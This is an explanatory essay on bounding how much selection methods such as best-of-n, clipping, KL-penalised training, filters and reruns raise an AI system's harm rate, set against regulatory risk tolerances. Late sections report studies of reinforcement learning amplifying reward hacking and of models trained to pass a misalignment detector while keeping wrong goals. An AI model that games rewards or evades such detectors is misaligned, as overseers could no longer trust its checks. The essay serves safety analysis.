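AI companies have published much less that an operator could use. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argues that AI developers should state their tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity, as other industries do. Until developers can measure severity, it suggests that they attach a probability to a described scenario, such as a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. When the paper appeared, no AI developer had explicitly set such a tolerance.

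xAI's safety policy specifies a harm event but no value of τ. It concentrates on requests with a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades AI companies' safety policies, gave it 0% for a fully quantitative tolerance because it puts no number on "non-trivial".

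The next table applies the published figures to a system that runs around the clock and makes 100,000 decisions a year, assuming that every decision could cause the harm.

| Limit | Yearly total | Tolerance per decision (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| FAA, one catastrophic failure condition | about 9 × 10^-6 | about 9 × 10^-11 |
| ONR, accident with 100 or more deaths, unacceptable level | 10^-5 | 10^-10 |
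| ONR, death of a particular member of the public, unacceptable level | 10^-4 | 10^-9 |
| *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, example for critical infrastructure | 10% | 10^-6 |

The last column also gives the highest base harm rate at which the operator could use the system at all, even with no selection. The AI example is 10,000 times looser than the nuclear limit for an accident with 100 deaths, which amounts to 13.3 bits of selection. Some of the gap reflects the different harms, since infrastructure damage need not kill anyone. The AI example also only illustrates a format, so an operator should not treat it as a considered judgement of what society should accept.

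Researchers disagree about whether anyone should set such numbers for AI. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, support risk thresholds because these directly specify how much risk is too much. A capability threshold instead specifies an ability, such as helping to build a weapon, that would make a system too dangerous. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because risk is harder to estimate reliably than capability. They consider regulators the most legitimate choice to define the acceptable level of risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* also cites aviation as a case where the regulator sets the limit, and asks developers to consult the public when they set their own limits.

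Critics doubt that the numbers would mean much. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, society has never agreed on an acceptable level of risk from AI, so developers can use the language of safety engineering to give a "veneer of safety" to thresholds that nobody can verify. Zamalloa-Chion (2025), in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk*, collects strict limits from fields including bridges, dams and nuclear power, and thinks that people are far too comfortable with much higher probabilities of human extinction. Yet Zamalloa-Chion opposes rules that would demand "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments", and prioritizes abundant caution over perfectly calibrated estimates.

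For selection budgets, the objection is stronger against p than against τ. Any choice of fraction implies a tolerance, so an operator cannot avoid having one. A system that draws from its top 1% with a base harm rate of 10^-6 accepts a risk of up to 10^-4 per decision, and stating that figure lets other people dispute it. The base harm rate p is a claim about the world. A developer who wants more selection has a reason to claim a low rate, and choosing τ carefully does not correct an invented value of p.

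### Several kinds of harm

Most systems could do more than one kind of harm, and people tolerate a misdirected payment much more often than a death. The bound covers every event at once, so the operator can calculate a budget for each class of harm and use the smallest:

b ≤ the smallest of log₂(τ₁/p₁), log₂(τ₂/p₂), …

Suppose minor harm has a base rate of 10^-6 and a tolerance of 10^-4, a ratio of 100, which allows 6.64 bits. Grave harm has a base rate of 2 × 10^-9 and a tolerance of 10^-7, a ratio of 50, which allows 5.64 bits. Grave harm therefore sets the budget, and the system may draw from its top 2%. The probability of minor harm is then at most 5 × 10^-5, half of what the operator tolerates.

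A single act of selection can multiply the probability of each class of harm by at most the same factor, so the bits don't have to be divided among the classes. The class with the smallest budget need not be the most severe. In the FAA's scheme, the limit becomes 100 times stricter with each step up in severity. If an AI system's base harm rates also fell 100-fold with each step, every class would allow the same number of bits. Where the base rates fall more slowly than the limits, the most severe class has the smallest budget.

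Operators can inflate the budget by splitting one class of harm into many. Suppose grave harm in the example is split into ten kinds, each with a base rate of 2 × 10^-10. If the operator gives every kind the full tolerance of 10^-7, each appears to allow 8.97 bits, 3.32 more than before. But the ten tolerances add up to 10^-6, ten times the original limit. To prevent this, the operator has to divide the tolerance among the kinds, as the British authorities did for Concorde, or keep a separate limit on grave harm as a whole.

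### A limit on expected loss

When harms vary in size, an operator may prefer to limit the average loss. The bound on expected costs gives a budget in the same way. If C₀ is the expected cost of one random draw from the base distribution and C is the highest expected cost that the operator accepts for one decision, the budget is

b ≤ log₂(C/C₀)

This version suits a tolerance stated as probability times severity. It also makes a yearly total simpler to divide among decisions, because expected costs add exactly. A limit of $1 million a year over 100,000 decisions allows an expected cost of $10 per decision. If a random draw costs $0.50 on average, the ratio is 20 and the budget is 4.32 bits.

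But an average can hide a serious risk. A 1 in a million chance of losing $10 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $10, yet a company that could easily absorb a $10 loss might not survive losing $10 million. An operator also has to assign deaths a dollar value to include them in the sum. The operator can deal with rare disasters by limiting their probability separately and using the smaller of the two budgets.

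In the earlier trading example with 52 costly plans, a random draw costs outsiders $2.5 million on average. If the operator accepts an average of $10 million, the ratio is 4 and the budget is 2 bits, so the fund can draw from its top 250 plans. But if both crash-causing plans are among those 250, the chance of a crash is 0.8%. An operator who tolerates only a 0.5% chance has a budget of 1.32 bits for that event and must draw from at least the top 400 plans, which also limits the average loss to outsiders to at most $6.25 million.

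## Which selection methods keep to the budget

The budget formula covers any method that caps the *probability ratio*, which is an action's probability under the selecting system divided by its base probability. In the formula, b is the base-two logarithm of the largest ratio. An operator with a base harm rate of 10^-6 and a tolerance of 10^-4 needs a method whose ratio never exceeds 100, or 6.64 bits. The examples below use these two rates unless otherwise stated.

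Exact top-q selection has a largest ratio of 1/q, so drawing from the top 1% uses this budget in full. This is easy when the system can sort a list of its options, as the trading fund's can. A language model has no such list, because it can produce far more texts than anyone could score. The operator has to estimate the score that only 1% of random outputs reach, then have the model draw outputs until one reaches it, which takes 100 draws on average. If the estimate is too high and only 0.5% of outputs reach it, the ratio is 200, and the system may do harm twice as often as the operator tolerates.

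### Best-of-n

Best-of-n needs no threshold. The system draws n candidates from the base distribution and takes the one with the highest score. That candidate can be harmful only if at least one of the n is harmful, and n independent draws all avoid harm with probability (1 − p)^n. Therefore

P(harm) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ n · p

The same argument applies to any event, including a single action, so no action's ratio exceeds n and best-of-n uses at most log₂ n bits. An operator who keeps n at or below τ/p stays within the tolerance. In the running example, that allows up to 100 candidates. The trading fund, with a base harm rate of 0.2% and a tolerance of 1%, can draw five plans and choose the most profitable, and the chosen plan will cause a crash at most 0.996% of the time.

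The rule n ≤ τ/p is slightly stricter than necessary, because n · p overstates the chance that at least one candidate is harmful. The difference matters only for large tolerances. With a base rate of 0.1% and a tolerance of 50%, the simple rule allows 500 candidates and the exact formula allows 692. For tolerances of 1% or less, the simple rule allows at most about half a percent fewer candidates than the exact formula.

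The proof does not depend on the score, so the bound holds even for an adversary who knows which candidates are harmful and chooses among the n on that basis. An ordinary score can cause harm as often as this adversary. Wachi and colleagues construct a case with two possible outputs, both of which pass a safety filter. The unsafe one has the higher score, so it is selected whenever it appears among the candidates. If it makes up 1% of the base distribution, best-of-100 returns it 63% of the time and best-of-500 returns it 99% of the time. As the unsafe output's probability p falls, the average errors of the filter and the score shrink toward zero, but about 1/p candidates are still enough to make harm likely.

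Best-of-100 can select an action from outside the top 1%, because all 100 candidates miss the top 1% about 37% of the time. If the harmful actions were exactly the top 1%, drawing from the top 1% would always cause harm, while best-of-100 would cause harm about 63% of the time. This advantage is negligible when harm is rare. At a base rate of 10^-6, the worst-case probability of harm is 10^-4 for both methods, to within a tenth of a percent.

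Each of the n candidates has to come from the base distribution. Wachi and colleagues exclude beam search and Monte Carlo tree search from their results because these methods work step by step and do not draw independent candidates. Both methods use scores to decide which partial outputs to extend, so the finished candidates have already been selected. An operator who counted ten finished candidates from a beam search as n = 10 would leave out that earlier selection.

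### Picking at random among the best k of N

Best-of-n can only use whole-number ratios. If the tolerance is 1.5 times the base harm rate, even best-of-2 exceeds the budget. The system can instead draw N candidates and pick at random among the k with the highest scores. Picking at random from the best two of three has a ratio of at most 1.5.

To prove the general bound, let X be the number of harmful candidates among the N. At most X of the best k are harmful, so the chance of picking a harmful one from this batch is at most X/k. The average value of X is N · p, so averaging over batches gives

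P(harm) ≤ N · p/k

The method therefore uses at most log₂(N/k) bits. If no whole number k gives exactly the ratio the operator wants, the operator has to round k up. With 250 candidates and a maximum ratio of 100, picking from the best three gives a ratio of at most about 83, while picking from the best two could give 125.

This method also separates the number of candidates from the amount of selection. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes it for language models for this reason. With best-of-n, the loss from errors in a learned score can keep growing as n grows. Under the best-k rule, the paper's bound on this loss depends on N/k, so an operator can draw more candidates at the same N/k without raising the bound.

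Sriraman and Block show that the rule performs almost as well as exact top-q selection. Its win rate, the chance that the selected output beats a random draw from the base distribution, differs from that of exact selection by at most 1/N when the same score is used to select the output and decide the winner. The probability of an event can differ between the two methods by much more than 1/N, contrary to the paper's claim. With N = 100 and k = 1, the rule is best-of-100, which lands outside the top 1% about 37% of the time, while exact selection never does. With N = 1,000 and k = 10, the figure is still about 12%. The bound of N · p/k is unaffected, because its proof does not assume that the two methods are close.

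### Clipping an optimised policy

Some systems start from a *policy* (a rule that gives each action a probability) that has already been trained to score highly. Such a policy may make some actions enormously more likely than the base distribution does. *Clipping* lowers any probability that exceeds β times the action's base probability, where β is a ceiling that the operator sets. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) clips an optimised policy against a safe one in this way and chooses β from data.

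If π(a) is the optimised policy's probability for action a, clipping replaces it with the smaller of π(a) and β · P₀(a). These clipped values add up to some total Z, which is below 1 whenever clipping has removed anything. Dividing by Z turns them back into probabilities, but it also raises every one of them:

P(a) = min(π(a), β · P₀(a))/Z ≤ (β/Z) · P₀(a)

The guaranteed ratio is therefore β/Z, and the probability of harm is at most β · p/Z. The selection counts as log₂ β + log₂(1/Z) bits against the budget. Vyas and colleagues prove the same result for their copyright guarantee.

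The second term can be large. Suppose training has produced a policy that takes a harmful action 90% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base distribution, and the operator clips it at β = 100. Clipping lowers the probability of harm from 0.9 to 10^-4 and leaves the combined probability of ordinary actions at 0.1. The total, Z, is 0.1001, and dividing by it raises the probability of harm to almost 10^-3, about ten times what the operator tolerates. The operator has to lower β to about 10 to meet the budget. Some ceiling will always work if the tolerance is above the base rate and the policy gives every action in the base distribution some probability, because lowering β moves the clipped policy toward the base distribution.

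If a system has too many possible actions to sum over, it can clip by drawing repeatedly. It draws an action from the optimised policy and keeps it with probability β · P₀(a)/π(a), or always keeps it if this value is above 1. Otherwise it draws again. Each new draw is another chance to pick something harmful, so the bound has to include Z. Z is also the share of draws that the system keeps, so the operator can estimate it from a log. Vyas and colleagues suggest setting the ceiling at the median ratio, so that the system keeps half its draws and clipping adds one bit to the bound. Z can differ between requests, so an average over all requests may hide some for which the system rejects nearly every draw.

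The system can avoid most of this added risk by not returning to the optimised policy after a rejection. If it does nothing instead, and doing nothing is harmless, the probability of harm is at most β · p. If it takes a random draw from the base distribution, the probability is at most (β + 1 − Z) · p. In the example with β = 100, that comes to 1.009 × 10^-4 instead of almost 10^-3. Performance would suffer, however, because the system would fall back on ordinary behaviour 90% of the time.

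### Why a limit on KL divergence is different

Developers often use KL divergence, the average behind the weaker copyright guarantee, to describe how far a system has moved from its base distribution. In bits, it is

D = Σ P(a) · log₂(P(a)/P₀(a))

KL divergence is the average base-2 logarithm of the ratio, so a system whose ratio never exceeds 100 has a KL divergence of at most 6.64 bits. But a system with a KL divergence of 6.64 bits can still make some actions hundreds of thousands of times as likely.

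To find how much harm a given KL divergence permits, we sort all actions into two groups, harmful and harmless. Let h be the probability that the system does harm. The KL divergence between the two-outcome distributions is

h · log₂(h/p) + (1 − h) · log₂((1 − h)/(1 − p))

Grouping outcomes together never raises the divergence, a standard property listed in *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016), so the expression above is at most D. A system can make it exactly D by keeping the base distribution's proportions within each group and changing only how often it picks from each group. The worst case is the value of h above p that makes the expression equal to D.

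With p = 10^-6 and D = 6.64 bits, the solution is h = 0.38, where the first term is about 7.07 and the second about −0.43. A system with this KL divergence could therefore cause harm up to 38% of the time, while a limit of 6.64 bits on the ratio would keep the probability of harm to at most 10^-4.

We can also solve for the KL limit that would hold harm to 10^-4. Setting h = 10^-4 makes the first term 0.000664 and the second −0.000143, for a total of about 0.0005 bits. That is nearly 13,000 times smaller than the limit on the ratio, and a system held to it could hardly differ from the base distribution.

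Rearranging the two-outcome formula gives a simple approximation. The parts that do not involve p add up to no less than −1, so

h ≤ (D + 1)/log₂(1/p)

For the example, this gives 0.383, close to the exact answer. The base harm rate appears only through its logarithm, so making harm rarer in the base distribution helps very little. If p fell from 10^-6 to 10^-12, the harm probability permitted by a KL divergence of 6.64 bits would fall only from 38% to 18%, whereas under a cap on the ratio it would fall a millionfold.

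### The chi-squared measure

The chi-squared divergence, χ², gives more weight to large ratios. It is easiest to work with C = 1 + χ², which is the average probability ratio over the system's choices, where KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio:

C = Σ P(a)²/P₀(a)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that a sum of products is at most the square root of the product of the sums of squares. To apply it, we write each harmful action's probability as √P₀(a) multiplied by P(a)/√P₀(a). The squares of the first factors add up to p over the harm event, and the squares of the second add up to at most C. Therefore

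P(harm) ≤ √(C · p)

If the operator knows only that C = 100, the probability of harm is guaranteed to be at most √(100 × 10^-6), or 10^-2. This bound is far lower than the 38% that KL divergence permits, but 100 times higher than the bound from capping the ratio at 100.

Wachi and colleagues prove a tighter bound, in which the probability of harm can differ from the base rate p by at most √((C − 1) · p · (1 − p)). The two bounds are nearly equal at C = 100 but differ when C is close to 1, because √(C · p) never falls below √p, which is 10^-3 here, even for a system that only imitates the base distribution. With the tighter bound, an operator can guarantee a harm probability of at most 10^-4 by keeping C below about 1.0098.

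KL divergence, the logarithm of C and the logarithm of the largest ratio all belong to one family, the *Rényi divergences*, which privacy researchers use to limit how much a published result reveals about any individual. Each member has an order, α, and higher orders give more weight to large ratios. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) gives a bound for every order above 1. With the divergence D_α in bits, it is

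P(harm) ≤ (2^D_α · p)^((α − 1)/α)

At order 2, the exponent is one half, which gives the square root. As the order grows without limit, the exponent approaches 1 and the bound becomes 2^b · p. As the order approaches 1, the divergence becomes KL divergence and the exponent approaches zero, so even a very small p barely lowers the bound.

The next table shows the most harm that is possible when an operator knows only one of the three measures.

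| Base harm rate (p) | Largest ratio is 100 | C is 100 | KL divergence is 6.64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| 10^-6 | 10^-4 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| 10^-9 | 10^-7 | 3.2 × 10^-4 | 0.25 |
| 10^-12 | 10^-10 | 10^-5 | 0.18 |

Exact top-1% selection fits all three columns. Every action it can take, apart from one at the boundary, has a ratio of exactly 100, so the average ratio is 100 and the average logarithm of the ratio is 6.64 bits. The system is as safe as the first column shows, but an operator who knew only its KL divergence could not tell it apart from a system that does harm 38% of the time.

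Best-of-n, a widely used method, has the same problem. Its ratio is close to n only for candidates near the top of the ranking and lower for the rest, so its KL divergence is less than log₂ n. Researchers commonly give this divergence as ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this formula is an upper limit, not the exact value. If a model has only two possible outputs, equally likely, the KL divergence of best-of-n never exceeds 1 bit, however large n is.

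For best-of-100, the formula gives a KL divergence of 5.2 bits. The n · p bound still limits harm to at most 10^-4 of the time, because no action's ratio exceeds 100. Another system with the same KL divergence and no cap on its ratio could do harm 31% of the time. Entering 5.2 as b would be wrong even for best-of-100, because it would give a limit of 3.7 × 10^-5, and the true worst case is almost three times that.

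### Language models trained with a KL penalty

Developers commonly train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. They first train a reward model to predict which outputs people prefer, then train the language model to score highly on it. From each score they subtract a penalty proportional to the language model's KL divergence from the model they started with. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) says the penalty's main purpose is to limit the effect of errors in the reward model by keeping outputs similar to those the reward model learned from. Developers often adjust the weight of the penalty during training to hold the KL divergence near a target.

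Such a developer reports an average KL, so an operator cannot enter that figure as b. If a developer reports 6.64 bits, the operator's guarantee is the one in the table's last column, not 100 times the base harm rate.

Beirami and colleagues give the policy that best trades off score against the KL penalty. It multiplies each output's base probability by e^(r/w), where r is the output's score and w is the weight of the penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If scores run from 0 to R, the largest ratio of new probability to base probability can come close to e^(R/w). *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares this with a penalty on chi-squared divergence, where the largest ratio grows only in proportion to R/w. With R/w = 20, the KL penalty allows a ratio of up to 485 million (28.9 bits), while the chi-squared penalty allows at most 21 (4.4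 bits).

An operator who knew R and w could in principle use e^(R/w) as the cap. But the cap holds for the ideal policy, which real training only approximates. If training raises an output's probability too much, that output's ratio could exceed the cap.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) have more confidence in the penalty. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, they write that it keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if those outcomes are unlikely under the base policy. Their paper is mainly about a different weakness, errors in a base policy that imitates people. They are right that KL divergence heavily penalises a system for often doing what the base policy almost never does, and that some other measures are much worse. For example, a limit of 1% on total variation distance lets the probability of harm rise by one percentage point, however rare harm was under the base policy.

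But at ordinary KL values, the claim holds only if "unlikely" means extremely unlikely. For a KL divergence of 6.64 bits to keep harm below 1%, the base harm rate would have to be about 10^-202. Single texts can be that improbable. Kwa and colleagues searched for strings of text that a reward model would score highly, and the best one they found had a probability of about 10^-582 under the language model Llama 2-chat. A policy that produced this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 19 bits and gain very little reward, so in that case the penalty works as intended. However, a harm event usually includes an enormous number of texts, some of them fairly ordinary, and their combined probability will be far above 10^-202.

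Training may also reward concentrating on rare outputs. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely high scores are not very rare, a policy can reach any average score, however high, with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, by producing extreme outputs a small fraction of the time. They tested two openly available reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, so this incentive may be weak today. Light tails limit how much score a policy can gain for a given KL divergence, but they don't limit the probability of harm, since harmful outputs may not need extreme scores.

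An operator with a trained model can get a usable guarantee by measuring the ratios themselves. For any ceiling β, some of the model's probability lies above β times the base probability. This excess is the 1 − Z that clipping would remove, and Sriraman and Block use the same quantity to measure distance from a base model. Without clipping, the probability of harm is at most

β · p + (1 − Z)

The second term is hard to make small enough by testing. To show with 95% confidence that the excess is below 10^-4, the operator would need about 30,000 outputs in a row with no ratio above β. With β = 100, the bound would then be 2 × 10^-4, which is still twice the tolerance.

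Clipping the model while it is in use is more practical. If the excess is small, the system rejects very few outputs, Z is close to 1, and clipping has almost no effect on performance or bits. If the excess is large, it will be visible in the number of rejections, and a system that replaces each rejected output with a random draw from the base distribution still does harm at most (β + 1) · p of the time.

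## Selection by filters, training, retries and people

A cap on the probability ratio keeps harm within the tolerance only if it covers every step between the distribution used to measure p and the final action. Ranking by score is often only one of several steps. A safety filter may discard most candidates before the ranking, a person may choose among the finalists, and developers may have trained the model further since its harm rate was measured. Any of these steps can make harm more common, so each uses some of the allowed bits of selection.

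### What a filter does to the harm it misses

Suppose a filter passes a fraction a of the candidates drawn from the base distribution, and a share m of the harmful ones gets through. The harm rate among the candidates that pass is then

P(harm, given a pass) = m · p/a

If the filter cannot detect the harm, m can be as high as 1, and the harm can become up to 1/a times as common. For example, a filter that passes 20% of candidates can turn an unseen harm rate of 10^-6 into 5 × 10^-6, which counts as log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. This happens when harmful candidates have the features that the filter selects for. If the trading fund's filter rejects plans that borrow heavily, and the crash-causing plans borrow very little, all the crash-causing plans will pass while most other plans fail. If passing were unrelated to harm, m would equal a and the harm rate would stay at p.

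A filter reduces a harm only if it passes harmful candidates less often than candidates in general. Suppose a harm has a base rate of 10^-4, and a filter blocks 90% of the harmful candidates but passes only 20% of all candidates. The harm rate among the candidates that pass is then 0.1 × 10^-4/0.2, or 5 × 10^-5. The filter has halved the harm rate, although a reader might expect a tenfold cut from its 90% detection rate.

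The verifier that Bengio and colleagues study is a filter of this kind. Making it stricter should reduce the harms it can assess, but also lowers the pass rate. A verifier that passed one plan in 1,000 would use up 9.97 bits of the selection allowed for each harm it failed to recognise.

Wachi and colleagues show how to use a filter's average error to limit the harm rate among the candidates it passes. Their filter gives each candidate a safety score from 0 to 1 and passes those above a threshold, such as 0.95. A harmful candidate should score 0, so each one that passes has a squared error of at least 0.95². If the average squared error over the base distribution is 10^-4, harmful passes make up at most 10^-4/0.95² of all candidates. Dividing by a pass rate of 20% gives a limit of 5.5 × 10^-4 among passes, so even this small average error doesn't ensure that the harm rate stays within a tolerance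 of 10^-4.

Adding filters helps less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest, because filters tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, examined how eight language models judged 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems. On average, a judge accepted a wrong answer about 51% of the time. A third of the wrong answers got past at least six judges, compared with the roughly 15% expected if the judges' errors were independent. If a second filter catches none of the harmful candidates that the first one missed, but rejects half of the remaining candidates, it can double the harm rate.

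### Adding up the bits

When selection happens in stages, the largest ratios multiply and the bits add. If a filter makes no candidate more than 5 times as likely, and a ranking then makes no passing candidate more than 16 times as likely as it was after the filter, no candidate ends up more than 80 times as likely as at the start.

Suppose a system draws candidates until 16 have passed a filter with a 20% pass rate, then keeps the highest-scoring of the 16. It does this four times and shows the four remaining candidates to a person, who picks one.

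| Step | Largest multiple | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that passes 20% | 5 | 2.32 |
| Best of 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Person chooses one of four | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 320 | 8.32 |

The person's choice among the four winners counts as 2 bits, however they choose, because the chance that at least one winner is harmful is at most four times the chance for each. The total also equals the average number of draws in the whole process, since finding 64 candidates that pass a 20% filter takes 320 draws on average.

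With a base harm rate of 10^-6, the probability of harm is at most 3.2 × 10^-4. An operator who counted only the ranking would calculate 1.6 × 10^-5, which is 20 times too low. If the tolerance is 10^-4, the budget is a factor of 100, which the process exceeds. The operator could remove the person's choice, which reduces the factor to 80, or keep it and rank only 5 candidates at a time, since 5 × 5 × 4 = 100.

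If the system shows the person the four best candidates from a single batch of 16, the person's choice adds nothing to the total selection, because the factor of 16 already covers every way of choosing from that batch.

A person who recognises a harmful option will reject it, so human choice may well make the system safer. The operator can count this benefit only after measuring it, and only for harms that people recognise. If the person edits the chosen plan, the bound no longer applies, because the edited plan may be one the base distribution almost never produces.

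### Where to measure the base harm rate

If the operator measures harm among candidates that have passed the filter, the measured rate includes the filter's effects, good and bad. The operator then leaves out the first line of the table, and the total falls to 6 bits, or a factor of 64.

Counting the filter twice can make the budget too strict or too loose. In the earlier example, where the filter halves a harm rate of 10^-4, the rate measured among passes is 5 × 10^-5. An operator who also subtracts 2.32 bits for the filter gets a budget that is safe but five times too strict. An operator who halves the measured rate again, to account for the harm the filter catches, gets half the true rate, so the actual harm may exceed the tolerance.

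A rate measured after a filter applies only to that combination of model, filter and threshold. Iyengar compared 17 models on programming problems, using a basic set of tests as the filter and a more thorough set to identify wrong programs. The basic tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by the much stronger GPT-4o. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that among programs that pass such tests, those from weaker models are more often wrong. The two findings are compatible because stronger models write fewer wrong programs. In the formula, a stronger model raises m, but it also lowers p and raises the pass rate a, which together outweigh the rise in m. An operator who changes the model therefore has to measure the rate again, even if the filter stays the same.

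The situations have to match too. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without a test driver intervening. This suggests a failure rate below one per million miles, but only under the same operating conditions. The estimate could fail if human drivers became more aggressive around such vehicles. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises a more basic problem for quantilizers, which is where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected error.

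If harm were measured at the end of the process, no selection step would need to be counted separately. But each observation would take 320 draws and a person's attention, and the result would not apply to a process with more candidates or a different ranking.

### Models already trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes high-reward outputs more likely, so it is a form of selection. It needs to be counted only if p was measured before this training, because a p measured in the trained model already includes its effect.

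The selection from one training method can be counted directly. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) train a model to produce in a single draw what best-of-n would have selected from its earlier version. They note that repeating best-of-n on its own results multiplies together the numbers of candidates from each round. If each round of training reproduces best-of-2 exactly, ten rounds are equivalent to best-of-1,024 from the original model, or 10 bits of selection.

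For other methods, anyone with access to the model from before and after training can calculate how much more likely training made a particular output. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses this ratio to estimate the reward a model was trained on. But the account needs the largest ratio over all outputs, and a harmful output with a very large ratio may never appear in a sample.

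Some evidence suggests that training changes models only modestly, though this depends on the method. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that reinforcement learning with rewards from automatic checks mostly re-ranks tokens (words or pieces of words) that were already plausible under the original model. *Rebellious Student* (2026) describes a variant that turns tokens with an original probability below 1 in 1,000 into the model's top choice over ten times as often as the methods it was compared with. Small changes to token probabilities can also compound over a whole text. If training doubles the probability of a token at each of 20 positions, the full text becomes about a million times as likely.

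Over a whole run, training can greatly amplify *reward hacking*, where a model earns its reward by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs on programming tasks with loopholes, and measures how long it took until at least half of a model's attempts were hacks. If hacks start at 1 in 10,000 attempts and reach half, training has amplified them 5,000-fold, or by 12.3 bits. Models that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach half sooner.

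*Countdown-Code* (2026) fine-tuned models on data containing some hacks before training them with reinforcement learning. All of them began reinforcement learning with a hacking rate near zero. The rate then peaked at 80–90% in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B but stayed near zero in Llama3.1-8B. A low starting rate therefore did not show whether a model would hack often later in training.

Training can also reduce harm. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compared ordinary reinforcement learning on coding tasks with reinforcement learning that rewarded hacks, using the same two models. After ordinary training, both models hacked less on one benchmark than they had before training. On another benchmark, they hacked 0.5% and 6.4% of the time after ordinary training, but 52% and 13% of the time after training that rewarded hacks. Since training can raise or lower the rate of harm depending on how it is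 done, the operator should measure p in the trained model.

Training a model to pass a filter also makes earlier measurements of that filter unreliable. The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* describes a case in which only 10% of training methods produce an AI with the intended goals. A test passes 90% of these AIs and 10% of the others. If developers discard every AI that fails and try another method at random, half of the AIs that pass will have the wrong goals. The filter formula gives the same answer, 0.5, when m is 0.1, p is 0.9 and a is 0.18.

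If developers instead penalise AIs during training for failing the test, about 90% can be expected to have the wrong goals, according to the post, the same as with no test. This assumes that a small change is enough to make an AI with the wrong goals pass. The formula gives the wrong answer here because m was 10% only for AIs not trained to pass the test.

### Rerunning until someone likes the result

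A person who dislikes a result can often run the system again, and may keep no record of the results they rejected. If every run is a fresh draw from the base distribution, then

P(harm) ≤ p × average number of runs

Each run has a probability p of being harmful whatever the earlier runs produced, so the average number of harmful results the person sees is p times the average number of runs. The person can accept a harmful result only if they have seen one, so the probability that they accept one is at most this average. The bound holds even if the person's standards change or they go back to an earlier result. An average of five runs counts as 2.32 bits, the same as a filter that passes 20%. If each run is the best of 16, the total is 6.32 bits.

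Rerunning with a fixed test does not make the accepted results safer. Iyengar proves that the chance of submitting a correct answer can never exceed the share of correct answers among those the test accepts, however many attempts the system makes. Stroebl and colleagues add that problems needing more attempts tend to be harder, and that wrong answers to these are more likely to pass the test. An average over all requests can therefore hide the most dangerous ones. A request that usually takes 200 runs uses 7.64 bits, even if the overall average is five runs. Capping every request at eight runs avoids this problem, because no request can then use more than 3 bits.

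### Changing the score after seeing results

Suppose the trading fund draws from its top 20% of plans, which keeps the chance of a crash at or below 1%. The operator has four profit forecasts, looks at the plan each would select, and then decides which forecast to use. Each forecast alone keeps the chance within the limit, but the chance that at least one of the four plans causes a crash may be almost 4%. Choosing among the forecasts adds 2 bits of selection to the 2.32 bits from the ranking.

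In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues prove the general rule for analysts who choose their next step after seeing earlier results from the same data. If each of K options leads to a bad event with probability at most β, then an option chosen after seeing the data leads to a bad event with probability at most K · β. They also show that the bits of selection add over successive choices.

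If an operator can write any new score after seeing the results, there is no useful limit on K. The n · p bound still applies, whatever the score, if the operator is choosing among n independent draws. An operator who picks at random from the best 10 of 1,000 candidates can rewrite the score after seeing them and still use a factor of 100, because no candidate has more than a 1 in 10 chance of being picked. But the score has to stay fixed once the random pick is made. If the operator can keep changing the score and picking again until they like the result, they could end up with any of the candidates, and the factor could be as high as 1,000.

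### Searches that learn from earlier scores

Many search methods use the scores of early candidates to produce better candidates. A programming agent may revise its code after each failed test, and developers commonly use the results of earlier training runs to decide what to try next. The later candidates are no longer draws from the base distribution, so the number of candidates gives no bound on harm.

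Counting the plans a search scores can greatly underestimate the chance of harm. Suppose a plan consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, and the base distribution decides each with a fair coin. The plan is harmful only if all 20 answers are yes, so p is 2^-20, or about 10^-6. The score is the number of yes answers. A search starts from a random plan, reverses each choice in turn, and keeps the change whenever the score goes up. It scores 21 plans and always ends at the harmful one. Treating these as 21 independent draws would give an upper limit of about 2 × 10^-5 on the probability of harm.

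The theorem from Dwork and colleagues gives the right answer if the operator counts possible feedback sequences instead of candidates. The search receives 20 yes-or-no answers about whether a change raised the score, so there are 2^20 possible sequences. If the sequence were fixed in advance, the final plan would be as random as the first and would do harm with probability p. Using the real answers can multiply that probability by at most 2^20, which brings the limit to 1. This method works only if the search, with its feedback fixed in advance, would be no more harmful than the base distribution. That is hard to establish for a language model that rewrites its own drafts.

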